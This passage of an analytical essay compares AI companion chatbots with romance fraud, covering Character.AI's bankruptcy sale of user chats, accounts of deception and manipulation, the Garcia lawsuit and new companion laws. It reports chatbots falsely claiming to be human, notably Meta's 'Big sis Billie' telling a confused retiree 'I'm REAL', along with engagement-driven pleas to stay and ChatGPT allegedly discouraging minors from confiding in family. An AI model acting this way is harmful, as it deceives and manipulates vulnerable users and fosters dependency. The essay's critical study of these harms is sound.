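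The example is hypothetical, but companies could charge attached users more without outsiders noticing. An audit that used new accounts, as Rauh and colleagues' did, would not detect it. Most people would object less to a general price rise that reflected higher costs, even if attached users found it equally hard to refuse.

#### Companions altered or shut down

In early 2023 Italy's regulator barred Replika from using Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka then restricted erotic role-play. Namvarpour and colleagues found that complaints of sexual harassment fell sharply. The change therefore protected people who had never wanted the advances. Mills writes that other users grieved over the change in their companions.

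The defence fails for anyone who had subscribed for a romantic partner, because the app no longer delivered what they had paid for. But Luka took nothing extra from these users. Their loss was a harm but not extraction, because the company did not gain what they lost, whereas a fraudster's gain comes directly out of the victim's savings.

Soulmate's closure later that year shows the difference between the two even more clearly. Users had a few days' notice, which gave them time to say goodbye. One man, whom Scientific American calls Mike, said he felt he was losing "the love of my life". His loss would have been the same even if every subscriber had received all the service they had paid for. The subscription gave him access to Anne, his companion, but no way to keep her after the service ended. A company could reduce such losses by letting users take their chats and character settings elsewhere,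 though a different model might not produce a companion they recognised.

#### A company sold with its users' conversations

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell all or nearly all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but it was not profitable, even though millions of people gave it their attention and told it their secrets. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company blamed legal costs, but also told the court that its business was unsustainable even without them.

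Smirks and Pangs Acquisition opened the bidding for the app at $10 million. Its backers had set it up one day before Character.AI selected it. As Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge approved the bid on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. That was Octave Advisors, an investment firm.

A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The attorneys general said the data linked each chat to a user's profile and included risk scores for users the company had flagged. They also pointed out that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information,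 according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Oregon's attorney general objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The terms now exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. As of 5 December, the sale still needed the court's approval. A hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and completion was expected around the end of the month.

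The bid comes to less than $2 per remaining American account, and that includes the brand, the apps and the AI models. A buyer may therefore place very little value on someone's conversations, even if that person would be devastated to have them exposed.

The defence that users got what they paid for is weakest here. Many people confided in Character.AI's chatbots believing that the company would not sell what they said, and the proposed transfer came afterwards. The transfer resembles the fraudster's ask in its timing and, if the attorneys general are right about the policy, in breaking a promise. However, the company may have meant the promise when it made it, and privacy policies often make an exception for the sale of a whole business. This kind of loss also doesn't require attachment. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, draws a parallel with 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that also collected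 intimate data and went bankrupt. A companion, though, gives users a reason to keep disclosing more.

Character.AI replies that the chats are moving so that users can keep their accounts, characters and histories, and that this is not a sale to a data broker. This is a serious point, because deleting everything would protect users' privacy but inflict the loss that Soulmate's users suffered. Asking each adult whether to transfer or delete their chats would avoid both harms. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the original deal instead depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent.

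Even deleting a disclosure might not fully undo it. Jones argues that removing children's chats would not remove what the company's models had learned from them, and wants the court to establish how those models were made before anyone buys them. In one precedent for going further, a 2022 order required WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy both the data they had collected from children under 13 and any models built with it.

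## Deception when nobody is deceiving

A companion company can collect an attached user's money and secrets without anyone telling that user a lie. This leads to the most serious objection to the comparison with romance fraud:

1. Romance fraud wrongs its victims by deceiving them about who is there and what that person wants.
2. Deception requires a deceiver who intends to cause a false belief.
3. A companion product has no such deceiver, and its users know that it is a machine.
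4. The central wrong of romance fraud is therefore absent from companion products.

The argument assumes too quickly that users who know a companion is a machine are not mistaken about it. They can know this and still be wrong about what the company behind it wants.

### Whether deception needs a deceiver

Many philosophers accept the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The dictionary definition leaves out intention, which makes it too broad because a white object that looks red in a certain light would count as deceiving people. Philosophers who require intention say that accidental cases "mislead".

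Other definitions in the same entry are wider, and a company could meet some of them without ever scripting a lie.

| Definition | Who deceives | A companion company that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Someone who intentionally causes a belief they know or think is false | It instructs a character to tell users she is a real woman |
| Without a settled view | Someone who intentionally causes a false belief that they do not hold themselves | It wants users to believe the character loves them, and has no opinion on whether that is true |
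| By omission | Someone who intentionally lets a false belief arise or continue | It learns that some users think the character is human and does nothing |
| Without intention | Anyone who causes or allows a false belief | Its product misleads a user by accident |

In the entry's example, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her despite having no settled view. A company that sells a character's love without asking whether the software can love is in much the same position if it wants users to believe in the love and that belief is false.

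Deception by omission is the most relevant kind when nobody planned for the product to deceive. Even if nobody intended the chatbot's first false claim, staff may later learn that users believe it and decide not to correct it, in which case the belief continues because of their decision. But a company with millions of users can be sure that some are confused about something, so the charge of deception is serious only when the company knows of a particular false belief and could easily correct it.

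Dropping intention from the definition of deception does not help the critic much. In another of the entry's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi has caused Paul to believe something false, but she has hardly wronged him. If companion products deceive only in this sense, they don't share what is wrong with romance fraud.

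Functional deception is a narrower idea, covering behaviour that causes false beliefs and persists *because* it does, whether or not anyone intends this. Harmless hoverflies, for example, have wasp-like stripes. Birds mistake them for wasps and leave them alone, so the striped flies survive and breed. Steffi's remark does not fit this pattern, because she did not say "Lewis" as a result of the confusion it causes.

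To see what intention adds, suppose the owners of an automated romance scam die, but their program keeps messaging people and collecting payments in an account that nobody can open. A year later, a woman falls in love with one of its characters and sends her savings. Nobody alive intends to deceive her. A defender of the second premise can reply that the dead owners did, much as a trapper can be responsible for a trap that closes after his death.

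That reply doesn't work if nobody planned a fraud. Suppose a charity trains a fundraising chatbot to maximise donations, and the chatbot starts telling lonely donors that it loves them and needs an operation. The woman believes the same things and loses the same savings. Under the traditional definition of deception, the chatbot misled her but did not deceive her. That may be the correct use of the words, but she has just as much reason to complain, even if she can't accuse anyone of lying.

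Functional deception is harder to establish in a real product. Training might favour "I missed you" because users believe it, or because they enjoy it as they would a line in a film. Only the first would be functional deception, and the retention figures could look the same either way. In their published experiments, Chai and Meta tracked users' reactions but not their beliefs. Functional deception in companion products is therefore plausible but untested.

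### Manipulation that the user can see

Some wrongful influence involves no false belief. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk discusses a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She may see exactly what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel the trip.

A visible guilt trip does not count as manipulation under every definition. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses. Under that definition, a companion that openly begs a user to stay is not manipulating anyone who recognises the tactic. Klenk objects that whether a car salesman is manipulative would then depend on how alert the customer is. The definition would also suggest that victims are partly at fault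 for failing to notice, and that educating the public alone could solve the problem.

Companion users' experiences support Klenk on this. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide was frightened by the threat even though she knew the companion was not real.

In Klenk's account, a person manipulates someone by trying to get them to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons they have for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness. In a later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he prefers "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan their work in detail.

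Klenk's account of manipulation fits a company that compares two farewell messages and keeps the one that brings more people back. The company wants users to return, but its test does not record whether either message gave them a good reason to. On this account, the company could be manipulating users even if both messages were true and everyone who worked there meant well.

The account is broad enough, though, to cover parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining, and Klenk suspects that manipulation in this sense is often permissible. Showing that a companion product manipulates its users would therefore not show that it wrongs them as a fraudster does. The account also requires someone with an aim. A retention team has one, but a chatbot that pleads with users only because it was trained on novels may not.

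Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) sets out a view on which manipulation doesn't require an aim. In its hypothetical example, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, using viewing time to measure interest. The algorithm ends up showing extremist propaganda, because both sympathisers and people repelled by it keep watching. The engineer neither wanted nor expected this.

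On this view, a behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of the reason the behaviour exists. The second condition rules out coincidences. If a recovering drinker sees a stranger who resembles his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk, the stranger has not manipulated him, because the effect on him is no part of the reason the stranger looks that way.

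The second condition is hard for critics of companion products to meet. De Freitas and colleagues' farewell audit found little evidence that the apps' pleas were there because they worked. If the pleas come from imitating human farewells, they may be no more deceptive, in this sense, than the stranger's face. If a company noticed their effect and kept them for that reason, they would meet the condition.

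AI researchers have tried to make intention easier to test. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if changing their behaviour would improve its score and it has enough power over them to make the attempt worthwhile. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition under which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

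This definition does not require the system to be conscious. A chatbot trained on one exchange at a time could have an incentive to make users stay without planning anything. A model that worked out, before replying, how to stop a user from leaving would also have intent, even if nobody at the company had asked it to do that. The second premise could then be true without protecting the product, because the software would be the deceiver.

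*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests two more ways to deal with the missing intention. One is to attribute the designer's intention to the system, although this becomes more complicated when the system acts autonomously. The other is to require only that someone could have foreseen the harm, as in negligence. Small harms, such as an evening's laundry left undone, may also add up to years of wasted time.

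### Chatbots that say they are human

The third premise also assumes that users know what they are talking to, but some companion chatbots claim to be human. In early November 2026 Phillips asked chatbots on five services whether they were human. Pi's chatbot answered that it was an AI. Two on Character.AI said they were human, and one on Kindroid said "I am, mostly". One on Nomi said it definitely thought it was human, and later said it could not tell whether it was an AI. Of the two on Nastia, one said it was "not quite human", while the other said it was "fully flesh and blood" and asked whether Phillips had been talking to "sketchy characters".

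Three of these chatbots were clearly playing a part, one as Oscar Wilde and two as time travellers. Few people would take a chatbot's assurances literally when it is speaking as Oscar Wilde. The "flesh and blood" answer is harder to excuse, because nothing in it suggested role-play. These few exchanges show that chatbots still give such answers, but not how often or how many users believe them.

Thongbue Wongbandue believed a companion chatbot. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, Reuters, 2025) reconstructs his case from chat transcripts and interviews with his family. Wongbandue was 76 and lived in New Jersey. He had never fully recovered his mental focus after a stroke, and his wife had booked a dementia screening because he was having bouts of confusion. On Facebook Messenger he began chatting with "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta itself had created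 as a supportive older sister.

Billie's messages soon became flirtatious, although he had not asked for romantic role-play. The chatbot told him it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". He suggested that they meet first, and Billie offered to visit him. He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and later gave him an address in New York and a door code.

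In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and left to meet her, though his family tried to stop him. He fell in the dark while hurrying to catch a train, and died after three days on life support.

The conversation began with a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under Billie's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the name.

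Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. The rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting that users meet them. Current and former employees said the policies reflected the company's emphasis on increasing engagement. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it allowed such claims. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters were still flirting, proposing dates and insisting that they were real.

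None of this shows that anyone at Meta wanted Wongbandue to believe Billie was real. The fatal reply may have been a language model's ordinary continuation of a flirtatious scene. Deception by omission is a more plausible charge, but it depends on what Meta's staff knew about users who believed such claims, which Horwitz's report does not establish.

He was confused, so his case is weak evidence of what most users believe. But he had doubts, asked the right question, and got a false answer from the product. His daughter thinks the truth would probably have deterred him. The case is also a poor example of staged escalation, because the whole transcript is only about a thousand words.

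### Three false beliefs

Victims of romance fraud are usually wrong about who their partner is, what the partner feels and whose interest the relationship serves. A person can make one of these mistakes without making the others.

A man who uses his real name and photograph and video-calls a woman every night, while planning to take her savings and leave, is committing romance fraud even though he is honest about his identity. If another man uses a stolen photograph but loves the woman he writes to and never asks her for anything, she has a serious complaint against him, but he has not defrauded her. The false belief about the other party's interest therefore seems closest to the central wrong of the fraud, and telling users of an AI companion that they are talking to a machine does not correct it.

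#### What the companion feels

Many people know that their companion is an AI and still feel that it cares. Chen and Hiniker found that companions' behaviour blurs the boundary between real life and fantasy. They also describe earlier research on the app Nika AI. Once a conversation passes fifty exchanges, the app's companion writes a journal entry about what was said and how it felt about the conversation.

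In the British trials, warmth raised the score for feeling understood, which also covered whether the AI seemed aware of people's thoughts and feelings. Kirk and colleagues found that people with a warm AI came to see it more as a friend and less as a tool. A month of conversations also shifted what participants believed about AI consciousness in general.

Not everyone agrees that such beliefs are false. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, argues that a robot's show of feeling is usually not deception. People cannot see into one another's minds, so they judge a partner's love by what the partner says and does. He thinks people should judge robots the same way, so a user is justified in treating a robot's care as genuine if the robot consistently shows the full range of behaviour expected of someone who cares.

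Existing companions often fail this test. Two minutes after one user downloaded Replika, it told her that it missed her, and Billie, which has no face, claimed to be blushing. Danaher was also writing about robots with bodies, whereas a chat product offers little behaviour except words. A model that imitates human writing could produce those words without feeling anything, so a companion's declaration of love is weaker evidence of feeling than a person's.

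#### Whose interest the relationship serves

Danaher is much more worried about robots that hide something, such as one that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. He calls it betrayal when a robot that acts as a friend secretly works against its user, because friendship creates duties of loyalty that an ordinary sale does not. He thinks a company that markets its product as a friend or carer should not escape those duties by pointing out that the product is a machine.

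He suggests asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve, a question named after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes the love letters that another man presents as his own. In a romance fraud, the signals always serve the fraudster's motives, while a companion's could serve the user's, the company's or both. A good-night message that comforts the user and also raises retention betrays nobody. The problem arises when the two interests conflict and the product serves the company's while still speaking as a friend.

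Danaher thus rejects one accusation against companion products but strengthens another. A friendship can be betrayed only if it is real, so if real friendship with a machine is possible, a company that secretly tunes the friend against the user does something worse than ordinary sharp practice.

Payment alone is not the problem. Imagine an elderly man pays a woman to keep him company for two hours every afternoon. He knows about her wages, and they do not make her kindness false. Now imagine her agency starts paying her a bonus for extra hours, and she begins to discourage his daughter from visiting. He still knows who she is and that he is paying her, but he now has reason to object because she is working against him.

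Disclosing the incentive helps only up to a point. Suppose a con artist tells a woman at their first meeting, "I earn money for every minute you talk to me, and I'll say whatever keeps you here." She finds this funny and stays. For three months he is attentive and charming, and whenever she tries to leave, he mentions his failing health. He has not deceived her about his motive. Some people would accept this bargain, and two of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees offered to pay for a relationship they knew was false. But the woman agreed before she was attached to him. By now she may need him too much to choose freely, and his honesty on the first day does not justify using her attachment to stop her leaving.

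Most companion companies are less candid than this con artist. Users generally know that a company wants their money, but they are less likely to know whether the company chose a particular plea because it keeps people talking.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from a forum for ChatGPT users. Some users suspected that ChatGPT ended its answers with "Would you like me to..." to maximise engagement. Others, often isolated or dealing with trauma, sought its affirmation. The researchers searched for posts about flattery and similar behaviour, so their sample provides little evidence about users who have never noticed it.

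Without a deceiver, companion companies are not committing romance fraud. But their users can still suffer the fraud's central wrong, because a product can work against someone who trusts it to be on their side, even if that person knows it is a machine.

### Whether disclosure changes attachment

If false beliefs about identity caused the attachment, telling people the truth should weaken it. To test this properly, researchers would have to tell some people that their partner was an AI, let others believe it was human, and follow both groups for weeks. No such trial appears to exist, and it would be hard to justify ethically. Gressel and colleagues hid the AI's identity from all their participants for a week, so they had no informed group for comparison.

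The closest evidence is a 15-minute experiment by Kleinert and colleagues. Telling people that their partner was an AI weakened the bond they began to form, but didn't prevent it.

Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial supports the same conclusion, since its participants knew they were talking to an AI and still grew sadder at parting. Their comfort with telling it personal things averaged 68 out of 100, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. But without a group who thought they were talking to a person, the trials cannot show how much stronger the attachment would have been without disclosure.

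Victims of romance fraud usually learn the truth after they have become attached. Vera stayed with her fraudster even after the police told her he was defrauding her, and the users who mourned their Soulmate companions had always known the companions were AI. Disclosure may therefore be much better at preventing practical mistakes, such as travelling to meet someone who does not exist, than at preventing attachment.

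The timing and wording of a disclosure matter. Wongbandue's chat included one, but it had scrolled out of sight by the time he asked whether Billie was real. A truthful answer then would have been far more useful than the notice at the top.

All of this evidence is about disclosing identity. A company could also disclose its interest, for example with a label reading "We use this message because it makes people stay longer." Researchers could randomly assign that label without deceiving anyone. If people shown the label ignored the message or left sooner, that would suggest they had relied on a false belief about whose interests the companion served.

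### The defence that it is all a story

Many companion users may know that the partner is invented and set that knowledge aside, as readers do when they cry over a fictional character's death. The novelist has not deceived those readers. On this view, the companion's "I love you" is a line in a play in which the user is also performing, and calling it false makes no more sense than accusing an actor of lying.

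Ordinary life has similar conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses the servant who says "Madam is not at home" when everyone understands that she does not want visitors. The words are untrue, but the servant is not trying to make anyone believe them. A companion's tender good-night could work the same way for a user who understands the convention.

The story defence explains why some people enjoy Ani's temper and others grieved for a Soulmate companion. It is also a reason not to treat every emotional reply as a lie. But a novel ends and is the same for every reader, while a companion tuned for engagement can change its next reply to keep a user from leaving.

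Both sides also need to know that they are in a story. Wongbandue did not, and he asked whether Billie was real to find out. Someone who sincerely asks "Are you human?" has stepped outside the fiction, so an answer in character becomes a false statement about the world. A chatbot may have trouble telling a sincere question from part of the game, but a false "I'm real" can lead a confused man to set off for a train, which is worse than briefly spoiling a scene with a needless "I'm an AI."

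Agreeing to a story also doesn't mean agreeing to everything the company does with it. A user may enjoy a jealous AI boyfriend without having agreed to let the company choose jealousy because it makes conversations longer. Some users would accept that if asked, just as television viewers accept cliffhangers. Others have made clear that they would not. Carlos, for example, was talking about his own marriage, not playing a scene, when he asked Ani to stop.

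## Responsibility and protection when nobody planned the harm

A company can be liable for harm that nobody there planned, because most legal standards of fault do not require intent to hurt or deceive anyone.

### From intent to defective design

Suppose a companion tells users "I'll be so lonely without you" whenever they try to log off, and some of them lose sleep because they feel unable to leave. The table simplifies each standard, and the details vary by country and by American state.

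| Standard | What the claimant has to show | How the company could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The company wanted the harm or knew it was practically certain | It adds the line to make lonely users unable to cancel |
| Recklessness | The company knew of a serious risk and ignored it | Staff report that users are losing sleep, and managers keep the line without investigating |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care against a risk it should have foreseen | It never checks how the line affects people who talk to the companion every night |
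| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous, however careful the company was | A gentler farewell would have worked just as well |

Fraud is among the hardest of these wrongs to prove. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a statement that they know is, or might be, untrue or misleading, and intend to make a gain or cause a loss. Companion companies intend to make a gain, but a prosecutor would also have to prove dishonesty, which is difficult if training produced the words and nobody at the company had considered whether they were true.

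Consumer-protection law often looks at the effect on customers instead. Florida's attorney general explains that state's rules in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), a complaint against the maker of ChatGPT. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The complaint also relies on a test under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Florida can fine a company up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, which requires only that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

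American lawyers often assess negligence with a formula from a 1947 ruling by Judge Learned Hand. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose the companion has a million users, and dropping the lonely farewell would cost the company $200,000 a year. If the farewell does $500 worth of harm to one user in 1,000, the expected harm is $500,000, so keeping it is negligent. But if half the users also get a dollar's worth of pleasure from it each year, dropping it costs $700,000 in all, and keeping it is reasonable. The answer depends on benefits and harms that companies rarely measure.

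### What changes once a company knows

Suppose the company tests the farewell on half its users and finds that more of them try and fail to cut down because of it. Before the test, a critic could say only that the company should have checked for this harm, but keeping the farewell afterwards without any precautions starts to look reckless. If managers keep it *because* users who cannot cut down also keep paying, they come close to intending the harm. It would still not be fraud unless someone also misled users, for instance by advertising the companion as easy to stop using.

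A link between heavy use and loneliness in a company's data would not be enough to show that the product makes people lonely. But A/B tests are randomised experiments, so a company that runs them can have better evidence of its product's effects on people than any outside researcher. If it tests only for retention, though, it could run hundreds of experiments and learn nothing about dependency.

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites leaked documents in which Meta's stated aim in training chatbots to message users first was to "improve re-engagement and user retention". This is evidence of a commercial aim, but not evidence that Meta knew the messages made anyone dependent.

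If companies were responsible only for harm they knew about, they would be safer not looking for it. The "should have known" standard reduces that incentive, and a duty to test would reduce it further. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. Because the proposal covers only minors, it would not have protected Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76.

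### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the most detailed ruling on a companion product so far. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, which required the judge to assume Garcia's account was true and decide whether it would support a claim. The facts below are therefore allegations.

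Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and fell in love with a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her. He gave up basketball, spent more time alone in his room and later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. The chatbot asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain other women's romantic interest.

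If true, this account includes several of the signs of dependency found in fraud victims, and a payment made after the attachment formed. The judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead.

| Claim | Does it require intent? | Ruling in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | No | Allowed for defects in the app, but not for ideas or expressions within it |
| Negligence | No | Allowed, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
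| Failure to warn | No | Allowed |
| Deceptive and unfair practices | No | Allowed, partly because characters insisted they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | No | Allowed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Intent or recklessness | Dismissed |

The claim for emotional distress failed for reasons other than the company's intent. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother, who brought the claim.

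The judge's distinction between the app and its ideas matters for engagement optimisation. Garcia complained about what characters said and about design choices, such as not checking users' ages and giving characters human mannerisms. The judge drew on a case in which a Florida court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the information it displayed. A rule for choosing replies that keep people talking looks more like a design choice than an idea. However, Garcia's case did not settle that point, and a company could argue that such a rule cannot be separated from the replies it selects.

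The unjust enrichment ruling bears on the defence that subscribers get what they pay for. Character.AI argued that Sewell had received premium features in return, but the judge would not say at that stage that access to the app was adequate compensation for his personal data.

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment barred the case. The judge agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not yet prepared to hold that a language model's output is speech. She cited an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves a decision to an AI. A company can weaken a fraud claim by showing that people had little say in a chatbot's words, but on this reasoning it would also weaken its argument that those words are protected speech.

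No court decided whether Garcia's allegations were true. According to ABC 17 News, a filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to reopen it or finalise the settlement. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's early ruling.

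The law professor Eric Goldman, who is sceptical of lawsuits over online addiction, warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give claimants false hope. JURIST quotes John McGinnis of Northwestern University, who argues that strict liability, which doesn't require fault, could discourage AI systems that do far more good than harm. His objection has less force against negligence, where a court can weigh the good a product does.

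A claimant can also win damages against a failed company and never collect them. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by the time it filed for bankruptcy, according to The News International.

### Replika and ChatGPT

The 2025 complaint to the FTC about Replika's advertising and design is at a much earlier stage than a lawsuit. It establishes nothing by itself, and the agency can act on it or ignore it.

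Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT with features that promote compulsive use, and that the product falsely presents itself as having human emotions to earn users' trust. Most of the complaint concerns other harms, including dangerous medical advice, suicide, mass shootings and false information, so Florida could win without proving anything about dependency.

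Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than it appears. The complaint cites the link between heavy use and loneliness in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, but that link does not establish that heavy use caused the loneliness. The complaint also discusses Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with GPT-4o, and quotes OpenAI's later admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission concerned the update of 25 April 2025, about two weeks after his death, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew while he was using the product, though other evidence may show that.

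On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, describes the suits as extending to AI the scrutiny that states had applied to social media. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

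When someone comes to trust ChatGPT and then gets bad medical advice from it, the harm follows trust, as it does in romance fraud. But a fraudster profits directly from the harm, whereas OpenAI gains nothing from the bad advice. Arizona makes the allegation closest to grooming. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, the state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with family or friends.

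OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. No court has yet ruled on whether the states' allegations are true.

### Which anti-fraud measures carry over

Warnings are the cheapest protection against romance fraud, but how well they work depends on timing. Most of the investment-fraud victims the FBI contacted in 2025 did not know they were victims, so they could learn something important from a warning. Warnings work less well once a victim is attached to the fraudster. Most of Whitty's interviewees had dismissed a friend's or relative's suspicions, and Vera went back to her fraudster after the police had told her the truth.

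A companion company should explain the risk of dependency before the first conversation. But this warning may protect the company more than the user. The judge in Garcia's case explained that, under Florida law, a claimant who already knew a product's risks cannot win a claim for failure to warn. A sentence in the terms of service could help the company in court without changing anyone's behavior.

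Payment delays give a victim time to reconsider. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A hold that long would have outlasted the 48-hour deadline that "Avery" gave Mandy. But he could have invented an extension, and a fraudster who has spent months on a victim can wait another three days. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to go further and order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person objects.

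None of this helps with a companion subscription, because a bank has no reason to stop a $15 payment to a lawful business. The company could impose a delay itself, by refusing to sell anything during an emotional conversation or by waiting a day before completing an unusually large purchase of virtual gifts. Such a delay would also have ruled out Replika's offer of lingerie pictures at the seventh message.

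A trusted third party can sometimes notice exploitation that the victim misses. American brokerage firms must ask customers to name someone the firm may contact if it suspects financial exploitation. The evidence that outside advice helps victims of romance fraud is mixed. Mandy's family and friends briefly persuaded her to stop paying, but a box of flowers won over Ann's sceptical friend.

Users of companion products could name a contact at the start and decide what would justify a message to that person, such as talking past 2 a.m. for ten nights in a row. Choosing in advance matters because an attached user may later resent the interference. But many people use a companion because it is private, and a report to a controlling husband could do more harm than the chatbot. The arrangement should therefore be voluntary for adults.

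Platform detection shifts the work of spotting fraud from the user to the company. Chen and Hiniker describe how Facebook Messenger warns users when a chat with a new contact matches common scam patterns, and offers to have an AI review the chat. Meta is also testing alerts for suspicious friend requests, such as those from accounts that appear to be in another country. Chen and Hiniker do not report how many frauds these features prevent. The content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested detected no grooming.

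A companion company has much better information for identifying dependent users than a content filter does, because it can see months of conversations, failed attempts to delete the account, and every payment. But it also profits from those users. It could use a program that identifies them to protect them or to sell them a more expensive plan, so an outside auditor would need to check what it does with the results.

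Reimbursement returns stolen money and gives banks a reason to prevent fraud. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending a bank transfer for up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. Yet the number of romance scams recorded by banks rose by 22% in 2025, the first full year of the rules. Cases might have risen faster without reimbursement, so the increase does not prove that it fails to deter fraud.

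A refund would do little for most companion users, who have paid small sums, and it cannot return two hours a night or repair a friendship. The incentive behind reimbursement applies better to companion products, because a company that has to pay for foreseeable harm has a reason to look for it.

### Laws written for companions

Lawmakers have also begun to regulate companion products directly. The table gives the rules most relevant to attachment.

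| Rules | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours of continued use; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose the AI if a reasonable person could be misled; maintain a suicide-prevention protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
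| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban since February 2025, disclosure since August 2026 | Tell people they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious; do not use certain harmful manipulative techniques |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft of December 2025 | Remind users after two hours of continuous use; do not make dependency a design goal; do not obstruct users who want to leave |

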